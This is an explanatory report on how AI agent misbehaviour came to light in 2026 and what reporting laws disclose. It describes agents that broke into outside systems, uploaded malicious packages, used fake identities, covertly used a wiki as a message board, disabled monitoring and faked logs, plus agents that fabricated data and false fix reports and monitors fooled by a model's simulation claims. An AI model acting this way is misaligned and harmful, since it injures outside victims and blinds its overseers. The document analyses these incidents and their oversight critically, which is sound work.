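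The near-doubling in July also looks less dramatic over a longer period. June's rate of 5.3 a day was about half the March peak, so most of July's increase was a return to an earlier level, and the new record is only 8% above the old one. If incidents had continued to grow by 47% a month from late February, there would have been about 60 a day by mid-July, six times the actual number. Unless agent use grew very little between March and August, reported incidents per use probably fell.

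By 9 August the observatory had identified 1,664 incidents. News reports give this as the total for 2026, but it may include the last months of 2025. If it covers everything since October, 966 incidents came after the study, or about 6.4 a day. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) says monitoring began in November, but the study's data start on 12 October.

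Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported that the observatory also found a growing proportion of severe incidents, although most incidents still caused no significant harm. In the recent cases, agents inserted fake user messages into a conversation to simulate consent, or imitated a user's writing style to authorise deleting source code. One OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place. A rising share of severe cases is more informative than a rising total, because growth in use would increase both minor and severe cases. But the share could also have risen because users stopped posting about minor cases.

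The OECD's monitor then recorded news of the July figure as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). That entry is based on the three hundred incidents already in the first collection, so anyone who treats the two collections as independent evidence will count the same posts twice.

### Forged screenshots

Anyone can fake a screenshot in a few minutes. The scoring instructions filter out the most likely sources of fakes, such as advertising, scams and jokes, and the model also assesses whether the evidence is plausible. The researchers admit that some fakes may get through. They could not authenticate one of their most interesting finds, a screenshot that seems to show Claude trying to deceive a second model that summarised Claude's reasoning.

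The researchers published their full scoring prompt, which lets others check the method but also lets a forger run a fake through the same model and revise it until it scores 5. Thirty successful fakes would have raised July's total by a tenth. A rival company or a campaign group might have a motive, though there is no sign that either has tried. X could also affect the count by restricting searches, and it has the same owner as Grok, one of the chatbots in the data.

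The researchers compare their system to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Individual reports may be inaccurate, but together they are still valuable. The comparison is fair as long as readers remember that such schemes can alert doctors to an unexpected reaction but are poor at measuring how common it is, because most patients never report anything. For individual cases, the researchers suggest contacting the person who posted and giving priority to shared chat links.

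### Ordinary errors that look like scheming

The scoring rules exclude incidents where a mundane explanation, such as a misunderstood instruction, is at least as likely. Yet the researchers concede that incompetence may better explain the most harmful cases they found, including several deletions. In the case of the wiped drive, for example, the coding tool ran its command on the whole drive instead of one project's folder, which looks more like a mistake than a deliberate act.

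An AI system's statements about its own motives are also weak evidence. The researchers warn that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer, so they put more trust in cases that rest on observable actions. The same caution should apply to confessions, which feature in many of the posts. One coding agent repeatedly said that it had fixed a bug, produced fake data to support this, and explained that it had done so to stop the user being angry. The fake data are evidence of deception, but the explanation may only be the kind of answer that a chatbot trained to please gives to an angry user.

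The researchers reply that this problem should shrink over time, because as models get better at complex work, it becomes harder to believe that one misunderstood a plain instruction. They propose tracking the share of incidents that look strategic rather than mistaken. This would be a better indicator than the total, but it depends on the judgement that is hardest for the scoring model.

### Changing habits

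People post about what seems new or what others are already discussing. After the story of the deleted emails spread in February, users whose agents had ignored a command may have been more willing to post about it. Merging duplicates removes the 111 extra posts about the emails but not the posts about other incidents that the story prompted. Interest can also fade, which might explain the drop in June just as well as an improvement in the models would. The observatory cautions that the spread of AI tools and people's willingness to speak up affect its figures, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

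The researchers' main answer is the gap between 4.9-fold and 1.7-fold growth. If posting had merely become fashionable, they would expect weak and strong reports to grow at similar rates, but the share of screened posts that reached the threshold rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Developers may have learned to attach a full transcript because other users demanded proof, so a complaint that would have scored 3 in October could have scored 5 in March. The researchers themselves list better evidence in posts as a possible cause of the rise.

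Coverage is narrow. Software developers posted most of the incidents recorded in 2026, as Eastern Eye noted. Confidentiality rules may prevent employees from sharing transcripts, and people who use chatbots for health advice or homework may not recognise deception. The researchers expect that searching Reddit and the code-sharing site GitHub would turn up more cases. They think the true number is almost certainly higher than their count, and say only AI companies' internal monitoring could show by how much.

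Successful deceptions are the hardest to count, because a user who believes an AI's false report doesn't know there is anything to post about. If AI systems became better at hiding what they do, the number of posts could fall while the danger grew. The researchers therefore recommend tracking how sophisticated the reported deceptions are, since a shift towards subtler ones might give some warning before users stop noticing them.

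## How the 2026 break-ins by AI agents came to light

Between January and July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against outside people and organisations without permission. No ordinary user was present to post a screenshot, and several of the victims noticed nothing. The organisations involved later published dates for much of what happened, so readers can work out how long the public waited to hear about each case.

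### Dates and delays

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | When the victim learned who was responsible | When the public learned | Delay from first event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models inside Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19 July | 20 July | 16 July (the break-in); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 5 days; 10 days |
| Three incidents with Anthropic's Claude models | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 3–4 months for the earliest |
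| A fourth Claude incident | January | Anthropic, August | By early September | Early September | 7–8 months |
| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August | 10 days |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 10 September | 10 September | 24 September | 98 days |

The public learned soonest about the two cases in which security monitoring detected the activity within days. The Claude incidents took months to become public because nobody noticed them until Anthropic's staff searched old records.

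### What Hugging Face could and could not see

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and had reported the attack to the police, but they did not know which model the system used. They thought it might be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions.

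Both guesses suggested a human attacker, so a reader on 17 July would probably have classified the case as misuse. Four days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack while trying to cheat on an internal hacking test. That made it a case of agents doing things nobody had asked for. Hugging Face could show that an AI had carried out the attack, but it took OpenAI, which ran the agents, to explain why.

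Accounts of how long the intrusion lasted differ mainly because they start from different dates. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July, or three days. The agents had reached the internet on 8 July and had found and tested Hugging Face users' credentials on 10 July, so counting from those dates gives six or four days. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had disclosed exactly when the attack took place. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 41 days after Hugging Face's announcement.

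iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cited people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat. OpenAI's own dates support them. Its security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the compromise began and three days after Hugging Face had told the world about it.

### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

OpenAI could have acted sooner. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test that later led to the break-in, but advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, the security team found that agents had compromised an internal service. It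 made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

These warning signs came early enough to be useful. The first sightings came about six weeks before the compromise of Hugging Face, and the June alert came two weeks before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The public learned about these signs only in August, too late to help Hugging Face.

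Three independent researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment. They concentrated on 7–13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation, so their report could not establish whether the company should have acted sooner.

### Anthropic searches its own records

In response to OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began a review on 23 July, two days later, to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. A run is one attempt by a model at a task. By the next day, staff had identified six runs in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three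 organisations. In four of the six, Claude had accessed the same organisation's systems.

Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not detected anything, although in one case Claude had got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Evidence of the earliest break-in had been in Anthropic's files since April, but without the search, these break-ins might never have become public.

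The first search found six such runs in 141,006, or about 0.004%, but it was incomplete. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and that the agent had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

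Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Because the larger collection included many records that had nothing to do with hacking, the rate would fall from one run in 23,501 to one in 69 million (seven runs in 481 million transcripts). That drop reflects the wider search and does not show that the models had become safer.

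Automated searches can also miss some of the most worrying cases if they rely on an AI system's own account of its actions. Anthropic tested some of its new monitoring tools on the incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the tools treated this as true.

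### AISI's 19 actions

AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers, and it stopped the tests within an hour. The monitoring was not designed to watch the tests, and the agents had already been acting on the live internet for up to three days. According to Cyber Daily, AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery and ten days after the agents' first action.

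Some accounts give 17 actions and others 19. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 in total, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They took place in 10 of 122 runs. Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, and the other nine runs were among the 43 in which AISI tested Mythos 5. AISI stresses that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, as most belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent.

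AISI's rate of affected runs, 8.2%, is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two rates can't be compared directly to judge how the models behaved. AISI counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude got into somebody's systems. AISI had also deliberately given every agent internet access, and some of its runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by permitted means. Neither rate is an estimate of how often an agent in ordinary use would attempt or carry out a break-in.

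### Traces in public view

Some outsiders had seen the activity of AISI's agent before AISI made its announcement. In the most serious case, the agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who was also suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. Neither had any way of knowing that the fake contributors came from a British government test.

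Something similar had happened in one of the Claude incidents. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. To PyPI, it presumably looked like any other malicious upload. Public traces like these may be fairly common, but outsiders lack the information to connect them to an AI company.

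In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, were searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. They told Reuters they had found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. OpenAI's agents had been using it as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) put the number of posts at roughly 17,000, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were easy to spot on a site with so little activity, but a few hundred of their posts might have gone unnoticed on a busy one.

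The edits went back to mid-May, so they had been visible for over three months before the researchers published their report on 4 September. OpenAI already knew about the episode, and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had stayed quiet about it for weeks.

The discovery led to a wider search. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a group of volunteers, the Swarmchasers, who say they have found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most finds consist of a handful of posts, and many lack independent confirmation. The volunteers can read the agents' posts but usually can't tell who was running the agents.

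### Ninety-eight days in Australia

The Medicare case shows that delay can have more than one source. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* dates the breach to 18 June and says OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, 84 days later, on 10 September. The public heard on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke about the breach. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported his complaint that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. But the government already knew about the breach for the last 14 of the 98 days it took to reach the public, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra. A government can have good reasons to wait, such as securing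 its systems first, but waiting still leaves the public uninformed.

OpenAI and the Australian government also disagreed about what the model had done. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI said the model had seen only aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking. Neither side had evidence that the model had reached anyone's personal records. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because the logs belong to the company and the government.

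### Nineteen cases and tens of thousands of episodes

OpenAI began disclosing its agents' misbehaviour more systematically in September. On 16 September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported six cases and a new process for staff to report problems internally. OpenAI disclosed four more cases a month later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI rated two of these "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. By then OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June.

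On 26 September, between those two announcements, Axios reported that tens of thousands of episodes were under investigation. An episode under investigation is not the same unit as a published case, so comparing this figure with the 19 cases doesn't show that OpenAI had disclosed less than 0.2% of its incidents. Other investigations show how far the numbers can shrink as people sort and group the evidence.

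| Investigation | Raw material | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | More than 17,000 logged events | 1 |
| DseWiki | More than 15,000 edits | 1 |
| AISI | 19 actions in 10 runs | 1 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 9.2 million transcripts selected for review | 4 |

Tens of thousands of episodes could therefore turn out to be a few large incidents, many small ones, or mostly false alarms. Investigators have to check each episode, decide which ones belong together and judge how serious they are. Until they finish, the larger number is mainly a measure of how much they have left to review.

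The smaller number is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying it did not disclose the wiki episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Under such a rule, the list would show how many kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI had seen, but not how often each kind occurred. OpenAI conceded that it needed standards for when to share such incidents. To make the two counts comparable, it would have to publish how many episodes it examined and how many it confirmed, how it grouped them, and how many runs it searched.

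### More incidents or more searching?

All the break-ins in the table became public between 16 July and 24 September, so anyone counting announcements would see a sudden outbreak. The break-ins actually happened in January, April, June and July, and the activity on the German wiki began in May. The AI Incident Database has the same problem when editors add old events late, but the effect is stronger here because one disclosure led directly to the next search.

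The searches cannot explain everything. Routine security monitoring caught AISI's incident, which took place after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face case, and found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common as training went on. That is a real change in behaviour, though only OpenAI could have measured it. Anthropic has run hacking tests since February 2025, and its earliest known incident is from January 2026. If its search covered 2025 as thoroughly as 2026, this would also suggest a change.

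After the first two companies came forward, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler argued that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Later cases strengthen the evidence that the problem extends beyond one company, but they do not establish a trend, which would require repeated searches by the same method. If Anthropic scanned each quarter's hacking tests in the same way and published the number of runs, a rise in the affected share would be hard to attribute to more thorough searching.

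### Faulty tests or a warning?

In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. Because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests, Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude's task was to break into a target, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* came to a similar conclusion after the second report. The same firm had built all four tests, which suggested that companies had poor control over the environments where they test models with safeguards off.

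There is a good case for this explanation. Better isolation would probably have prevented all four Claude incidents, and AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled what happened in its tests. An agent's behavior in a hacking test, where it is asked to attack things, is also a poor guide to how it would behave on an ordinary task such as booking a flight.

OpenAI, however, called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It argued that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Nobody had told AISI's agent to deceive people, and AISI wrote that it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The Medicare case is also hard to blame on a hacking test, because the model was researching the cost of public healthcare.

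The test-setup view depends largely on what the models would have done had they known their targets were real. Anthropic investigated this by rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 saw clearer evidence that the systems were real, it acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming this was allowed. It became much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model had stopped by itself, but it kept going in most reruns, so its restraint may have been luck.

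As a result, Anthropic changed its mind. In September it described the models' behaviour as misaligned and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. It still found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The improvement is encouraging, but 30% is high for behaviour that Anthropic had failed to predict in its pre-release checks.

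The evidence supports treating the incidents as a limited warning. Faulty tests explain how several agents came into contact with real victims, but not why some carried on after seeing signs that the victims were real. None of this shows that the models were scheming to escape human control.

Anthropic knows about its January case only because it went back and searched its transcripts. The Next Web points out that legal duties to report an incident begin when a company knows about it, and that finding out can be very expensive. A company that never searches its transcripts will have fewer incidents to report, so it may look safer to the public than one that does.

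## What reporting laws and company commitments make public

OpenAI and Anthropic announced most of their agents' break-ins voluntarily. California's law on reporting AI safety incidents, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), had been in effect since January 2026, but state officials concluded that it did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. If it had, OpenAI's report to the state would have been confidential.

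### Following an incident through SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

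The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law sets the bar for such risks at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.
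3. People lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and two further conditions apply.

A thief could therefore copy the weights of a leading model without creating anything to report, as long as no injury or catastrophe followed.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. OpenAI's security alert about Hugging Face came on 19 July, so OpenAI would have had to report by 3 August if the law had applied. It told the public on 21 July.

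| Stage | What the company must do | What a citizen can see |
|---|---|---|
| Before any incident | Publish a safety framework (large developers) | The framework, with any redactions |
| Release of a new model | Publish a transparency report, with summaries of catastrophic risk assessments (large developers) | The report, with any redactions |
| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers) | Nothing |
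| Within 24 hours, if lives are in danger | Tell a suitable authority | Nothing, unless the authority issues a warning |
| Within 15 days of discovery | Report the incident to the state | Nothing |
| Yearly from 2027 | Nothing, as the state compiles a summary | Anonymised, combined information |

An incident report to the state need only include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, though the state may share them with legislators, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

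Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Someone who finds strange posts on a wiki can alert the state, but that person has no right to learn what a company has told it about the same event.

The first annual summary will cover incidents that the office has reviewed. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, noted that the public won't learn which models were involved. A reader may learn that agents carried out three attacks on companies, but not whether the same developer was responsible for all of them.

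### Why the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The attack caused no injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category could have applied. That category covers a model that tricks its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only under two conditions. The deception must happen outside any test meant to provoke it, and it must show that the risk of catastrophe has risen materially.

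In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the condition about evaluations was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, since the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. Increased catastrophic risk seemed the hardest condition to meet. Most improvements in AI raise that risk to some extent, and this attack was far from killing dozens of people.

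The evidence of deception became stronger after Snow spoke. Sixteen days later OpenAI published its full report, and the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The question of catastrophic risk remains open. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a judgment about increased risk before an incident is reported, when officials often need the details of the incident to make that judgment.

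The deception category is the most useful for early warning because it is the only one that doesn't require someone to have been harmed first. It is also easy to overlook. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing, described only incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

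A later case may fit it better. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). These agents were not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. It would still take judgement to decide whether they had deceived OpenAI and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would make that judgement first.

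### Proposals to widen the law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reported that OpenAI wanted to define these incidents narrowly. A model's conduct would count if it could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information.

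The Hugging Face attack would fit this definition. The messages that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki probably would not, because posting on a wiki need not expose anything confidential. Incidents in which agents switched off OpenAI's own monitoring would not fit either, because no other organisation was involved. OpenAI's proposal would therefore have covered the incident that embarrassed it most but missed some evidence that its agents were escaping oversight.

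Arnold and Llerena suggest a broader test based on what would change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks. Companies would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of model weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was harmed. An agency could revise the list as it learned more, and investigators could demand details after a serious incident. This test would produce more reports, many of them about minor events, so Arnold and Llerena would give companies more time to report incidents that need no urgent response.

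On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing during training and after release, and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

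A change could still take more than a year. New Californian laws usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A bill passed in 2027 without that vote would usually apply from January 2028. Until then, the reporting threshold stays where it was in July unless the state finds a faster route.

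### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could fall outside all three laws. New York's reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, but its law takes effect only on 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes both laws as inspired by SB 53. As in California, the public mainly gets the companies' own safety documents, while incident reports go to officials. Arnold and Llerena criticise some states' limits on sharing companies' internal risk assessments, and warn that such information is of little use if it stays inside an Illinois agency.

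The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act lets European authorities share information with non-EU governments that have signed confidentiality agreements. American officials could therefore learn about an incident without the American public being told.

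### Checking a company against its own promises

The published safety frameworks are more useful to outsiders. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own rules but requires it to follow them. Anyone can compare a company's framework with the documents it publishes alongside its next model.

In September 2026, The Midas Project, a nonprofit AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) described the evidence. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, which committed it to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September,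 but none of their system cards gave a tier in any category.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that policy's highest rating for hacking ability. According to OpenAI, the newer document explains how its existing practices match legal requirements. This answer is reasonable for hacking, where the public received a rating, but much weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project found no such category in the older policy.

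OpenAI may have assigned the missing tiers without publishing them, believed that its older ratings were enough, or never done the assessments. Outsiders can't tell which, and the gap is not evidence that Astra was uncontrollable. But anyone could check online and find no public record of a promised safety check, which is a useful warning about the company's procedures.

A company can avoid such accusations by promising less. If OpenAI had written only that it would "consider" the risk of losing control, the Midas Project would have had nothing to look for. The penalty gives companies little reason to promise more, since the maximum is $1 million per violation. Three violations would cost at most $3 million, or 0.6% of the $500 million in revenue at which a developer is legally classed as large.

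### What investigators learned from OpenAI

Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek penalties under SB 53. On 16 November, he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which do not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and ignored warning signs.

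Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta's complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of them. No court has yet tested the claim.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and he pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. If other companies have similar totals, the gap between 80 and 27 may reflect the lack of a reporting duty more than anything specific to OpenAI. Outsiders can't check this because Bonta has published no comparable figures for other companies.

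### Employees who want to warn the public

Staff can sometimes reveal what a company leaves out. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who works on making training faster and finds a hidden message board may not qualify. A draft analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) would have protected contractors too. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Excluding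 contractors matters because outside firms sometimes build a company's safety tests, as one did for Anthropic.

California's general whistleblower law still protects other workers who report what they reasonably believe breaks the law. It helps less when something is dangerous but legal. For example, if an agent's break-in falls below SB 53's threshold, an employee can't accuse the company of breaking the law by not reporting it.

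Even for covered employees, SB 53 protects only disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not disclosures to journalists. Employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, and the attorney general's yearly summaries, which begin in 2027, will be anonymous. An employee's warning could therefore start an investigation long before the public learned of it.

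### Outside audits

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) identifies the lack of any systematic check on compliance as a central weakness of the law. California has to rely on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". In 2025 the committee amended the bill to require yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law left them out. Two newer Californian laws provide for approved AI auditors and a register of them, but according to Moses, neither requires a company to hire one.

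The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Mission Local noted in September, and members of Congress had little success demanding key records from OpenAI. The Governor of California described the federal approach as mostly voluntary in a November announcement. Under that approach, a company decides whether to let auditors in and what they may examine. News that a company had hired an auditor would therefore reveal little about safety unless the public could also see what the auditor examined and found.

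### How much secrecy is justified

There are good reasons to keep some incident reports confidential. A report may describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed, and publishing it would help attackers. Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Staff may be more willing to report a doubtful case if a rival or a lawyer can't use the report against them. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that disclose voluntarily face more scrutiny than those that don't, and that anonymous, combined reports could reduce this disadvantage.

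But the Hugging Face case showed the value of openness. Arnold and Llerena describe how academics, independent critics and employees of rival companies examined the public facts and asked questions that officials might have missed. Other organisations could also check their own systems, as Anthropic did within days. A confidential report to the Office of Emergency Services would have prompted none of this unless officials had passed it on.

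Security and trade secrets justify withholding technical details, at least until engineers have fixed the flaw. They are weaker reasons to wait a year before disclosing that an incident happened or what kind it was. The need for frank reporting is a better argument for withholding the company's name, because a company that expects bad publicity has more reason to decide that a borderline case doesn't count. California could publish the number and type of reports every few months without naming anyone, which would warn the public earlier without making companies much less frank.

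Confidential reporting can't solve the problem of narrow definitions. Suppose an agent lies to its developer and switches off a monitor during a test. The developer could decide that the agent was confused rather than deceptive, that the test was designed to bring out such behaviour, or that the episode didn't materially increase catastrophic risk. Any one of these judgements would remove the duty to report. Each might be made in good faith, and the state would probably never learn of it. If the first annual summary contains no incidents, readers won't know whether the year was safe or the companies decided that nothing qualified.

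## Data centres, chips and investment

Companies train and run frontier models in data centres, which are full of specialised chips and can draw as much electricity as a city. Outsiders can spot them without a reporting law, because satellites can photograph a site from the day builders start clearing the land. Epoch AI uses these photographs to estimate computing power and publishes the estimates in an open database. Outsiders can also find financial evidence of AI development in company accounts, stock market filings and possibly bond prices.

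### From cooling fans to computing power

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building shows roughly how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its analysts tell a data centre from a warehouse by looking for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear land and put on roofs. To count fans, the analysts buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

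Local permits add details that photographs can't show. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the number of planned buildings, the owner and the capacity of each generator. Companies sometimes also announce how many chips they have installed.

The estimate then has four steps:

1. cooling capacity = capacity per cooling unit × number of units
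2. IT power = cooling capacity / cooling overhead
3. number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
4. computing power = number of chips × operations per second per chip

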